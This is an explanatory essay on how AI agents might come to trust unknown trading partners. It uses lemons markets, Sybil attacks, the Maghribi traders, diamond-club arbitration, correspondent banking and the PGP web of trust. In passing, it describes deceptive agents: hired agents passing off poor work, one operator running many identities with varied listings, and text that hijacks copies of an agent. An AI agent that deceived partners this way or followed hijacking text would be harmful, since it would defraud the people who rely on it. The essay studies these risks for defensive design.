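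The 99 per cent check keeps the market open if it is introduced while most honest strangers are still there. If three quarters of the honest strangers have already left, an agent that uses the check to deal with strangers earns $5.34, and it would still do better with its known supplier. Reopening the market would then require many honest traders to return at about the same time, and none of them gains much by going first.

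*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a similar collapse in a used-car market where only the sellers know how good their cars are. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer the same price for all of them. If every car were for sale, the average quality would be 1 and buyers would pay up to 1.5. At that price, owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them. The average quality falls to 0.75, buyers now pay at most 1.125, and more owners withdraw. At any price *P* up to 1.5, the cars on offer have an average quality of *P*/2 and are worth only 0.75*P* on average to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

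The honest strangers in the supply example leave because buyers refuse them, whereas Akerlof's good sellers leave because the price is too low. The damage is similar, since honest business disappears in both cases. Akerlof counted that loss as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the victims lose.

The market does not always collapse completely. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) derives a critical rate of payment that keeps a market from being left with only its worst goods. In Akerlof's example, trade would survive if a car were worth at least twice as much to a buyer as to its owner. A stranger is also harder to drive out if their offer is much better. If the stranger sold the case for $180 instead of $190, the 99 per cent check would be worth paying for until about 55 per cent of strangers were dishonest.

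*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to agents that hire other agents from public registries. In its example, an agent reviewing a contract hires another to summarise the clauses on who must compensate whom. The hired agent advertises this skill but runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up the parties. The first agent puts the faulty summary into its report without noticing the error. A buyer that never discovers it got poor work can't learn how common poor work is, so agents may badly overestimate or underestimate *p*.

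Lenders face the same difficulty when they try to enter a market that depends on personal knowledge. Akerlof noted that large banks in Indian cities charged their best customers 6 to 10 per cent interest, while village moneylenders charged 15 to 50 per cent. The moneylenders knew the villagers and could avoid bad risks, so a newcomer who borrowed at the bank's rate to undercut them would tend to attract the borrowers they had turned away. An agent that began accepting strangers after most others had stopped would have the same problem.

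### What newcomers pay to be trusted

A newcomer can overcome some suspicion by accepting worse terms for a while. Friedman and Resnick used a game to show that worse terms for newcomers are hard to avoid. In the game, two players who cooperate gain 1 each, and two who cheat gain nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but a new name is free.

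Treating every newcomer well fails in this game, because a player could cheat in every round and return under a new name each time. If the players agreed that a single act of cheating would make everyone cheat from then on, that would deter rational players, but one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. Cooperation lasts when established players cheat newcomers some of the time and the newcomers cooperate anyway. A newcomer who accepts this counts as established from the next round, while a cheat who returns under a new name has to go through it again.

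These dues take from each player about half the value of one round of mutual cooperation. That is about 5 per cent of the gains from full cooperation for a player who stays ten rounds on average, and about 14 per cent for one who stays only four. Dues of this kind would therefore take the largest share from agents that someone sets up for a few jobs and then shuts down.

In real markets, a newcomer's dues often consist of taking the risk in the first deal. Friedman and Resnick describe an online market for playing cards where the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. If the stranger in the supply example had to ship the case before the dental practice paid, the practice would risk almost nothing, because a swindler who never shipped would not be paid. The newcomer would have to trust the practice to pay after delivery.

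Dues can also drive honest people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl deceived some 400 members for months. After the fraud came out, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies. Many members stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. In a market, departures like these would raise the share of strangers who are dishonest, even if the deceivers never came back.

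An entry fee is simpler than dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to keep out some honest newcomers can still be too low to stop the richest cheats. A $50 fee could deter a small wholesaler who expects a few $10 profits, while a swindler could recover it with one $190 fraud.

### One deceiver with many names

So far, *p* has been the share of strangers who are dishonest, but an agent sees only identities. The ten dishonest strangers in the example could be one operator using ten names. If that operator used 100 names instead, alongside the 90 honest strangers, *p* would rise from 10 to 53 per cent. Unless something limits the supply of identities, an agent can't rely on any estimate of *p*.

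Douceur considered how an agent might impose such a limit without a trusted issuer. The agent could require every stranger to prove it has some resource, such as computing power, by solving a puzzle within a set time. But an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could solve a thousand puzzles at once and pass as a thousand participants. The agent would also have to test everyone at the same moment, because an attacker could otherwise solve one puzzle and then solve the next under another name. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines what resources an attacker needs for each extra identity when identities share them.

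Having strangers vouch for one another fails as well. If an agent accepts anyone vouched for by, say, five others, an attacker needs to earn acceptance for only five identities. Those five can then vouch for any number of others.

Even a trusted issuer has to make sure that each party gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that Douceur offers no method for this, and in practice someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. Some systems depend on an issuer even though their designers didn't plan for one. Douceur points out that a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates those addresses. Websites also rely on that organisation when they check visitors calling themselves ChatGPT.

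An issuer can count the people behind agents instead of copies of software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified human principal and letting others see when several agents belong to the same person. A principal could still run a thousand agents, but they would count as one reviewer, and a ban could cover them all.

Expensive identities can also deter fraud, provided that a deceiver has to use up a new one for each attempt. A swindler who takes $190 from each victim and gets past the check once in a hundred attempts makes $1.90 per attempt on average, so the fraud loses money if an identity costs more than that. With the 90 per cent check, an identity would have to cost more than $19. Faking a reputation on ERC-8004 costs a few cents, which would deter almost nobody at these stakes. The better the check is, the less an identity has to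 cost, and the less it burdens honest newcomers.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, or immune to manipulation through fake identities, but that some asymmetric ones are. A symmetric function treats all identities alike, so an attacker can copy an honest network using fake identities and get the same scores. An asymmetric function starts from identities that the person asking already trusts, which an attacker cannot copy.

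Ramji and colleagues built an asymmetric score from payment records because reviews are poor evidence. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that over 98 per cent of feedback records on ERC-8004 include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. A second buyer has paid the same service $8 and has also paid $8 to a proofreader that the first buyer has never used. The simplest version of the score treats each payment as a link that can carry up to the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from the first buyer, through the translation service and the second buyer, to the proofreader. The result is $4, because the first buyer's payment is the smallest on that route.

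An attacker who owns a bad proofreading service can invent a thousand customers for it at little cost, but they add nothing to its score until they have paid the translation service that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can never exceed the amount it has spent at services the buyer already uses, however many identities it creates. They tested several versions of the score on the 813 buyers who had taken on a new provider. The best version put the provider that the buyer actually chose at the top of the list about 23 per cent of the time, out of an average of 381 candidates. Getting a bad provider to the top of all 813 lists would have cost $8,259, or 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under a standard rule that counts shared customers.

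Fooling a single large buyer was much cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could have reached the top of its list for $291. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses.

A score like this offers little help to complete outsiders. A new buyer has no known providers to start from, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that it begin with a curated allowlist. A new provider has no score until a connected buyer risks using it. Such scores resist fake identities by starting from existing relationships, which gives established providers an advantage even if nobody intends to shut others out.

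### Circles that last without any fraud

Closed circles can persist even if every stranger is honest. *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996) models an economy where people either exchange favours with a regular partner or buy and sell for money in an open market. A regular partner saves searching but can supply only one kind of good. The market has more variety, but a buyer has to find a seller. No court enforces the favours, but people return them because otherwise they would lose the partner and have only the market.

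Regular partnerships and the open market weaken each other. As more people rely on regular partners, fewer remain in the market, and finding a seller there takes longer. Losing a partner then hurts more, so partners go to more trouble for each other. When most people use the market, someone who cheats a partner can easily buy elsewhere, so favours between partners become hard to sustain.

In Kranton's model, people who enter the economy choose between trading in a market and trading with regular partners, based on which worked better in the previous period. Eventually everyone uses the same system, and which one depends on how many people used the market at the start. An economy can get stuck with either system even when the other would serve people better.

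Kranton gives examples of personal exchange spreading and of it declining. In Cairo, people used personal connections to get jobs and subsidised goods such as laundry soap. This left less for everyone else, who then needed connections too. The !Kung people of southern Africa largely gave up sharing after Botswana's government encouraged trade with them. They began to hoard goods and no longer faced their huts towards the centre of the village, where neighbours could see inside.

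In the supply example, suppose no strangers are dishonest but so few remain that finding one with the right supplies costs more than $3. After subtracting that cost, the $10 gain from a stranger is less than the $7 from the known supplier, so the agent stops looking. Software can search faster than people, which should make a thin market less of an obstacle for agents than it was in Cairo. But an agent can search only the sites it can access, and travel and retail sites often block programs whose operators they can't verify.

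The kind of purchase also matters. Kranton expects personal exchange to dominate when goods are similar and the same people need them repeatedly, and to be rarer when goods vary widely and people seldom meet. By that reasoning, an agent might buy gloves within a closed circle for years but go to strangers for a spare part for an old X-ray machine.

Kranton also warns that better legal enforcement of contracts might not break up personal exchange. The supply example gives a similar result for credentials. Even with a perfect, free check, the agent would earn only $6.92 per case after three quarters of the honest strangers had left, because in nearly a third of its attempts it would catch a deceiver and get no discount.

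Kranton's traders can start a partnership only when they first enter the economy, but an agent can add a partner at any time. A circle of agents could therefore grow by admitting outsiders one by one.

### What the model leaves out

Deceivers adapt to checks, which strengthens the case for dealing only with known partners. A check that catches 99 per cent of deceivers in its first month may catch far fewer once they have studied it, and if it catches fewer than about 95 per cent, the known supplier is again the better choice. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market where buyers can't observe quality. In the simulation, a seller with many identities writes its listings in a different style under each one to keep buyers from noticing that all the identities sell the same poor goods.

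Checks also turn away some honest strangers, which makes known partners more attractive. If the 99 per cent check wrongly rejected a tenth of honest strangers, the average gain would drop from $7.81 to $6.91, just below what the known supplier offers. Rejected strangers would also have more reason to join a closed circle.

Known partners carry some risk too. Someone can hijack a supplier's agent, or the supplier can take the money and disappear. If there were a 1 per cent chance of losing the $193 paid to the known supplier, the average gain from buying there would fall from $7 to $5. Even the 90 per cent check on strangers would then be better.

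Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of orders and could steal half of it. It earns 5 per cent if it stays honest, would need $50 to start again after a theft, and pays 2 per cent to tie up money in a deposit. By their formula, the deposit would have to be about 41 per cent of the orders to make stealing no more profitable than honesty on those orders. A smaller deposit might be enough because the agent would also lose future business by stealing, but any deposit makes honest work less profitable.

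The basic calculation also assumes that the known supplier's offer is gone by the time a stranger fails the check. If the agent can still go back and pay $193, catching a deceiver costs it much less. The agent would then gain $8.50 per case from the 99 per cent check at the start and $8.10 after half the honest strangers had left, and the check would remain worthwhile until more than four fifths had gone. A perfect free check would always be worth using. The danger of tipping is therefore greatest when a purchase can't wait or a known partner expects exclusive dealing.

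Limiting losses also makes dealing with strangers more worthwhile, and may do more than better detection. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. If escrow cost $1 and removed the whole loss, dealing with strangers would bring in $8 per case when 10 per cent are dishonest, and $7.18 after half the honest ones had left. Someone still has to decide whether the buyer got what they ordered, which is easier for a box of gloves than for legal advice.

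Small first orders, like the spending caps that some agent systems impose, limit the damage without a third party. They shrink the gain along with the loss, so they don't make any single deal more favourable, but the buyer learns something about the seller. A patient swindler can still deliver the first order and then steal the payment for a larger one. Friedman and Resnick also found that slow starts waste more than dues do, because both sides miss out on profitable business and neither receives what the other gives up.

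Finally, software may make some checks almost free. If the 99 per cent check cost nothing instead of $1, it would be worth using until 25 per cent of strangers were dishonest, rather than 17 per cent. But the cheapest software checks, such as verifying a signature, don't show whether the sender is honest. In this example, improving accuracy is also worth more than removing the cost. With 10 per cent of strangers dishonest, making the 90 per cent check free would add $1 to the average gain, while raising its catch rate to 99 per cent would add $1.71. After half the honest strangers had left, the higher catch rate would add $3.11.

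## How did merchants and banks deal with partners they could not check?

An eleventh-century merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send pepper to Sicily and wait months to hear what it sold for. The trader who sold it for him could keep the money, report a lower price than he received, or neglect the goods. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) studies how one group of Jewish merchants managed this risk across the Muslim Mediterranean. Historians call them the Maghribi traders, after the part of North Africa their families came from. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat stored old papers that might mention God.

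The overseas agents were people, but their employers had much the same problem as the dental practice. The employers had to rely on someone whose conduct they couldn't see, in a place where suing was difficult.

### Why nobody would hire a cheat

Greif argues that the traders formed a coalition. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) lists its supposed rules. Merchants hired only fellow members as overseas agents and made the work worth more to those agents than anything else they could do. No member would hire someone who had cheated another member. If a known cheat later hired an agent to handle his own goods, the agent could cheat him without losing his good name.

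In Greif's model, merchants have a selfish reason to obey the rule against hiring cheats, even if a cheat is skilled, available and in the right port, and the merchant he robbed is a competitor. A man whom nobody else will hire has less to lose, so he is more likely to cheat again.

Suppose an overseas agent earns 10 dinars a year more from members of the group than he could elsewhere, and at some point has the chance to steal 60. If he expects nine more years in the trade, honesty is worth 90 dinars to him, so he doesn't steal. Any single job might last only four more years, because merchants die, go bankrupt or change their routes, but an honest agent can then find another employer in the group, while a known cheat can't. If a merchant hired the cheat anyway, he would lose only four years of extra pay by stealing, or 40 dinars, so he would take the 60. The merchant would have to pay him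 a premium of more than 15 dinars a year to keep him honest. An agent with a clean record therefore costs less, even if the two men are equally skilled and equally honest by nature.

The refusal to hire past cheats therefore works without punishing members who hire them anyway, but only if merchants expect each other to refuse. If they believed that only the victim would react to a theft, a past cheat would have as much to lose as anyone else, and they would have no reason to avoid him. News of the theft also has to reach merchants before they hire.

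Outsiders are less attractive for the same reason, even without a rule against them. An outsider who doesn't expect further work from the group has less reason to protect his reputation within it. Greif accepts that members sometimes used outsiders when the extra profit was large enough.

Letters show how the pressure could work. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. He eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. When a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, a Tunisian trader, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it, so his own trade served as a kind of deposit that others could seize.

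The Maghribis preferred to hire one another partly because many of them worked both as merchants and as overseas agents. A trader who did both had goods abroad and money owed to him there, which others could withhold if he cheated. Greif finds that 71 per cent of the traders who appear repeatedly in his sample did both, compared with 21 per cent in twelfth-century Genoa.

Greif also cites a trader who gave up money to avoid suspicion. Khallūf ben Mūsā sold an associate's pepper cheaply in Palermo, then sold his own at a better price. He shared the gain with the associate, though he had no legal duty to do so and planned to do less business with him in future. Greif takes this as a sign that Khallūf cared what the other traders would think.

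### What the documents can settle

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) reject Greif's claim that the Maghribi traders formed a coalition, arguing that none of his examples shows one. They say the Maghribis enforced agreements through the courts, much as European merchants did. Some traders did belong to a network of trusted associates, but Edwards and Ogilvie argue that it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders.

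Greif replies that his critics' references together contain at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and overseas agents that went to a Jewish court, and none that went to a Muslim one. They cite one case 13 times in their footnotes, under nine different descriptions. Their evidence of dealings with Muslims involves between six and ten people, out of at least 550 known Maghribi partners and agents, or less than 2 per cent. In Genoa, by contrast, a third of the people in long-distance trade between 1190 and 1192 were foreigners or came from nearby towns.

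According to Greif, the Jewish courts struggled to find people who moved abroad, had no independent way to verify an overseas agent's report, and charged no interest on late payments. In one case from 1085, a merchant went to court about ten years after forming a partnership, having received neither accounts nor money from his partner. These limits are better evidence that the courts were weak than the small number of lawsuits is, since, as Greif acknowledges, a court that everyone fears might also hear few cases.

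The case against Yaḥyā fits both accounts. Edwards and Ogilvie can point to his accuser's repeated, unsuccessful appeals to the court, and Greif to the accuser's later threat to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Greif himself says courts complemented reputation, because they made misconduct public, helped define cheating and dealt with debts that were easy to prove.

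Both sides therefore accept that the traders cared about reputation and sometimes used courts. They disagree about which mattered more and whether the group had a boundary. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg, 2011) argues that the business community did help enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed. Goldberg (2012), a book on the same merchants, describes how they used both gossip and the law. According to Bernstein, the book reports no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to.

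Greif's model is also hard to reconcile with how the traders paid each other. Most overseas agents received no wage, because merchants exchanged services of roughly equal value. Bernstein points out that a merchant who rewarded an agent by doing more for him would have increased what the agent owed in return. It is unclear how anyone could have paid the premium the model requires.

Bernstein's own explanation, based on about 200 letters, is that traders in each port knew one another well and a few of them had correspondents in other ports. Mathematicians call this pattern a small-world network. Suppose ten ports have 50 traders each. Connecting every trader to every other would take 124,750 ties. Connecting everyone within each port, plus two ties between each pair of ports, takes 12,340, and news could still get from any trader to any other in at most three steps. Fear of bad reports about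 them could then keep traders honest without a closed group, even if nobody kept a membership list or could expel anyone.

If Bernstein is right, traders can deal mostly with partners they know without shutting out newcomers. A newcomer who serves one trader well can become known to others through him. But the first introduction is still hard to get, and the letters come from people who had already been introduced.

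### The diamond dealers' club

The New York diamond trade had a membership list. Diamonds are easy to hide and carry away, and dealers often need credit because cutting and selling a stone takes months. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. Its members handled around 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

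An applicant needed two years in the industry and had to answer whatever questions the board asked. The club posted the applicant's picture for ten days so that members could object. A new member paid $5,000 to join and $1,000 a year. During the first two years, the board could end the membership for any reason. Members' children could join more easily, and the club admitted members' widows automatically. The club usually had a waiting list, but Bernstein attributes that mainly to a lack of space in the building, not to the difficulty of qualifying.

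Outsiders could also trade at the club if a member introduced them and guaranteed any debts they ran up there. They needed the board's approval, paid a fee and agreed to follow the rules. The sponsor collected 1 per cent of every deal. If the sponsor had to cover the full price when a visitor defaulted, sponsoring would be profitable only when fewer than about one deal in a hundred went bad. A member would therefore vouch only for people he knew to be very reliable, but the commission gave him a reason to look for them.

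Every member agreed to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators instead of to court. The club received about 150 complaints a year, and only 30 to 40 went to judgment. The arbitrators were dealers who could examine a stone themselves. They gave no reasons for their decisions and could order unusual remedies. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

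The club gave the losing member a reason to pay by keeping the judgment confidential if he complied. If he didn't pay within ten working days, the club posted his name and picture in its rooms and notified the other diamond exchanges in a world federation of twenty. Each exchange had agreed to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. Most dealers also traded abroad, so a dealer who defaulted in New York could lose business in Antwerp or Tel Aviv.

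The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. An expelled dealer had nothing more to lose and might sue the club, while a suspended one wanted to come back. Bankrupt members could return only after arranging to repay every debt in full, which ordinary bankruptcy law would not have required.

State law supported much of this. New York courts would refuse to hear a dispute that members had agreed to arbitrate, and they could enforce the arbitrators' award. The club rarely needed the courts' help, because a court case would have made the default public.

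Family and religion also gave dealers reasons to stay honest. Richman notes that dealers were honest even in their last transactions because they wanted their children to inherit the business. Many of the trade's brokers and cutters were ultra-Orthodox Jews who valued their place in their community more than a stolen stone. A rabbinical court could ban a defaulter from that community.

These ties weakened as the trade grew. In the late 1970s, laboratories began to issue certificates describing a polished stone's quality, which allowed people with little expertise to become dealers. Competition increased and profit margins shrank. Younger dealers knew their partners less well than their elders had, and often wrote down terms that would once have been settled with a handshake. Bernstein describes a gradual shift from a close community to a system that relied on technology to spread information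 about reputations quickly and cheaply. Legally enforceable contracts also became more common for some kinds of deal.

In 1992, Bernstein thought the industry had combined the advantages of both systems, at least for the time being. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) found that trust among dealers had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the trade's arbitration. Better information about stones had made entry easier, but it didn't help dealers judge whether a new partner would pay. The threat of having their picture posted is also weaker for dealers who don't expect the business to last.

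### A judge who keeps records

Strangers who don't belong to the same community can also trade safely if someone keeps a reliable record of who has failed to pay. The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed how in a 1990 model. Their traders meet a new partner for each deal. A private judge records unpaid judgments but has no police and cannot seize goods.

Each deal goes through the same steps:

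1. Each trader may pay the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A trader who was cheated may pay to complain, but only if he consulted the judge beforehand.
4. The judge examines the complaint and, if it is valid, orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat either pays or refuses, and the judge records a refusal permanently.

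Traders deal honestly with partners who have clean records and refuse to cooperate with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. Under the rule in the third step, a trader who hasn't consulted the judge can't complain, so his partner can cheat him without consequences. This prevents traders from saving the fee and relying on everyone else to check.

Suppose two honest traders gain 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner gains 2, and consulting the judge costs *q*. Let *δ* be the chance, after each deal, that a trader will go on to another. He can then expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) more deals, each worth 1 − *q*. If the damages are *J*, cheating doesn't pay when *J* is at least 1, the extra profit from cheating. But a convicted cheat will pay up only if *J* costs him less than losing his future business. Both conditions hold when

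1 ≤ *J* ≤ (1 − *q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Damages must also exceed the cost of complaining, or victims won't complain. If *q* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, any award between 1 and 8.1 deters cheating and still gets paid. If *δ* is 0.5, the upper limit is 0.9, so any award large enough to deter a cheat is too large for him to pay voluntarily.

In the supply example, a wholesaler who makes $10 on an honest sale and pays $1 for a record check earns $9 per deal. If he takes the practice's $190 and the judge orders him to return it, he'll comply only if he expects more than 21 further deals. A smaller advance would lower that number, as would a bigger profit margin, because each future deal would be worth more to him.

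The judge also needs an incentive to be honest, because he could take money to hide a bad record or threaten an honest trader with a false one. Milgrom, North and Weingast find that the prospect of future fees can keep him honest, provided that traders would stop using him if he abused his position. A victim of extortion has a reason to complain, but a trader who pays to hide his record will keep quiet, so the bribe may never be discovered. A judge who hears many cases also has more fees to lose than one who hears few.

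Medieval fairs, where merchants supposedly had their own commercial law, inspired the model. Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that this is a myth, since medieval trade had little room for a specialised law and merchants had little need of one. That is a good reason not to cite the fairs as proof that private judges work, but it doesn't affect the model's logic. The diamond club later used much of the same mechanism, although mainly for members.

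With a judge, traders no longer all need to know one another. A merchant in Bernstein's network depends on ties that take years to build, while a trader in the model needs only to know where to find the judge. The judge's record can also be short, since it contains only unpaid judgments. But the system works only if traders can be linked to their past judgments, which the model assumes. A cheat who could trade under a new name would have no unpaid judgments under that name.

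### Banks that dropped partners they knew

Modern banks have much better records than medieval merchants had, yet many have stopped dealing with partners they had worked with for years. A bank in Belize with no branch in New York can make dollar payments through an account at a larger bank there, called its correspondent. If it has no correspondent, its customers may struggle to pay for imports or receive money from relatives abroad.

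The number of active correspondent banking relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose, according to figures that the Bank for International Settlements compiles from the SWIFT payment-messaging network. Some of the fall reflects mergers and cost-cutting after the 2008 financial crisis, rather than banks refusing to deal with particular partners.

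The correspondent handles payments for people it has never met. It can examine the bank in Belize, but it relies on that bank to examine its own customers. If some of them launder money, regulators may penalise the correspondent. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion over failures that included poor controls on money laundering. International standard-setters later clarified that a correspondent need not check every customer of the banks it serves, but past fines could still make a bank cautious.

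Checking a small bank can cost nearly as much as checking a large one. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year. A small bank that pays $40,000 in fees would then lose its partner $10,000 a year, even if it were certain to be honest, while the cost would hardly matter for a bank that pays $2 million. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 billion fine would add $100,000 to the expected yearly cost of either relationship. The small bank would then have to pay almost four times as much in fees to be worth keeping.

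The refusals hit small places and low-margin customers hardest. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of banking authorities and three quarters of large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships. The Caribbean seemed to be the worst-affected region, and small Pacific island states also lost many of their links. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. Companies that send migrants' earnings home were especially likely to lose their accounts. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep it open, and the two later settled.

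A small bank that lost its correspondent could sometimes keep its access to dollars by routing payments through another bank that still had one, but this added fees and delay. With a longer chain, the bank in New York also knew even less about the people at the far end.

These figures show a drawback of measuring fragmentation by weighting each link by the business it carries. The lost links carried so little of the world's money that total payments kept growing, and a weighted measure would have missed most of the harm to a family in Belize or Somalia.

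Regulators and banks tried to make checking cheaper. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, encouraged shared due-diligence records and a standard identification code for companies. SWIFT opened a registry where a bank can file its documents once for many correspondents to read. The registry resembles the private judge's record, but a correspondent that relied on it remained responsible for its own decision. It could therefore reduce the cost of gathering documents, but not a correspondent's fear of being fined.

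### Traders that can be copied and renamed

A Maghribi trader couldn't easily take on a new identity, because other traders knew his name, birthplace and relatives. Nor could a diamond dealer, whose photograph was on the wall. But the operator of a dishonest AI agent can give it a new name and key in seconds, so a list of agents with unpaid judgments would mostly contain names no longer in use.

Attaching the record to the operator fits these precedents better, since the operator has money and future business to lose. But a company can also be easy to replace. The diamond club denied limited liability to people who traded there for a corporation, so that a dealer couldn't leave his debts with an empty company. A registry of agents would lack that protection if it accepted any newly formed company as an operator, without a named person or a deposit behind it.

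Because agents can be copied, it's unclear how far one agent's good record should extend. A thousand copies may run the same software for the same operator, so one copy's honest history is some evidence about all of them. But the copies may also share a weakness. If an attacker finds text that hijacks one copy, the same text may work on the others, whereas employers who learned that one Maghribi trader had been tempted by a bribe learned little about the rest. Trading partners could then reasonably agree to refuse all the copies until the operator fixes the flaw, even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

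Agents may also lack long horizons. The Maghribi trader expected years of work, and the diamond dealer hoped to leave a business to his children. An operator can create an agent for one sales campaign and then shut it down, which makes *δ* small for the agent even when the operator intends to stay in business. To restore the long horizon, judgments against one agent would have to count against the operator's other agents. The club's preference for suspension is relevant because an operator banned for good might as well start again under a new name, whereas the chance to earn a way back gives it some reason to keep the old one.

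News is the condition that software meets most easily. An agent can consult a record before every deal for far less than a letter from Palermo cost, and it won't forget to. False news is also cheaper to produce now. Abūn's associates knew his accusers, but most reviewers on ERC-8004 are suspected Sybils. The private judge's method would help, because only traders who consulted the judge before the deal can complain, and the judge examines each complaint before ordering damages. Examining complaints is harder to automate than storing them. A diamond arbitrator could inspect the stone, but a dispute over legal advice needs someone who can tell whether the advice was bad, and for a one-cent payment that person's time would cost more than the deal.

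Agents that work within a membership network could still deal with outsiders if a member agreed to cover any losses they caused, as the diamond club allowed. That liability would give sponsors a reason to check outsiders carefully, and a commission would give them a reason to look for newcomers. At a commission of 1 per cent, though, sponsors would rarely risk backing anyone unknown. If the commission were higher, they would admit more newcomers, but each newcomer would pay more to enter, much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick found hard to avoid.

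The history of correspondent banking suggests that marketplaces that check operators one at a time may exclude the smallest ones. If a check costs $50 a year and the marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, as Agoragentic does, an operator must sell $1,000 of services a year to cover the cost. At one cent per call, that is 100,000 calls. A large company could spread the cost of one check over thousands of agents, but a student with a single translation agent might not be worth admitting, even if the student was honest. Automation would make checks cheaper, but their cost could rise again if courts or regulators held marketplaces responsible for everything an admitted agent did. Marketplaces would then have good reason to drop their smallest operators first.

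## What happened to PGP, web certificates and email?

People could easily change their names on the internet long before AI agents existed. Email senders could type any name they liked, and a fraudster could copy a bank's website in an afternoon. Engineers responded in three ways. PGP users vouched for one another, web browsers relied on approved certificate issuers, and email services increasingly decided for themselves which senders to believe.

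### How PGP users vouched for one another

Phil Zimmermann developed PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing messages, in the early 1990s. To write to someone privately, a user needs that person's public key, but anyone can create a key with any name and email address on it. PGP users therefore checked keys for each other. After confirming that a key belonged to an acquaintance, a user signed it and often uploaded the signature to a public keyserver, where others could find it. These signatures form a web of trust with no central issuer.

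In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Hansen explains how he would choose a key for writing to H. Peter Anvin. Hansen and his friend John Hawley have confirmed each other's keys face to face, and Hawley has done the same with Anvin. Hansen can therefore look up the keys in Anvin's name and pick the one Hawley signed.

Hawley's signature means only that he believes the key is Anvin's. Hansen also has to judge whether Hawley checks keys carefully, and Hansen's software stores that judgment as a rating on his computer. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) explains how GnuPG, a free version of PGP, combines such ratings. By default, GnuPG accepts a key if the user fully trusts everyone on a chain of signatures leading to it, or if at least three separate chains lead to it. No chain may be longer than five keys.

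These rules limit the damage from careless signers. If one signer in ten is careless, a chain of four signers includes at least one careless signer about a third of the time. Three signers who checked the same key independently would all be careless only one time in a thousand.

The rules also make Sybil attacks difficult. An attacker can sign a false key with a thousand invented identities, but the software ignores those signatures unless the user has told it to trust the identities.

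### Why the web of trust stayed small

In December 2009, Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the keyservers' records of about 2.7 million keys. Only 325,410 valid keys had given or received a valid signature. The largest group of keys all connected to one another by chains of signatures had about 45,000 keys, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. Even the best-connected key in that group could reach only 40,100 others within GnuPG's five-key limit. Most keys in the group had signatures from just one or two others, so the rule about three separate chains was of little use for those keys.

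A newcomer could join the main group by exchanging signatures with a single member. The easiest member to find was often an organisation that signed keys for the public, such as the German publisher Heise. Ulrich and colleagues recommended getting a signature from one of these organisations, although they were much like the central issuers that the system was designed to work without. Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the main group. The owners of the rest can't have signed any key in the group, because doing so would have made them part of it.

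Part of the problem was that users had to meet people, compare keys and rate everyone's carefulness by hand. *DKVE* (2026), a proposal for checking keys in messaging apps, describes the web of trust as hard to use and says only a small subset of keys could fully benefit from it. Newer apps haven't made manual checking much more attractive. The paper cites research finding that people struggle with the codes Signal and WhatsApp provide for confirming a contact's key, especially when the two people aren't in the same place.

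People also often mistook the keyservers for a checked directory, like a telephone book, when they were closer to a list anyone could add to, writes Neal (2019), a developer of newer keyserver software. In *Dead Letters to Alice*, Leiding and Dähn (2016) tested 2.2 million email addresses from the keyservers and found that about 40 per cent no longer existed. A dead address doesn't make the key false, but the owner may no longer be around to replace the key or answer questions about the keys they signed.

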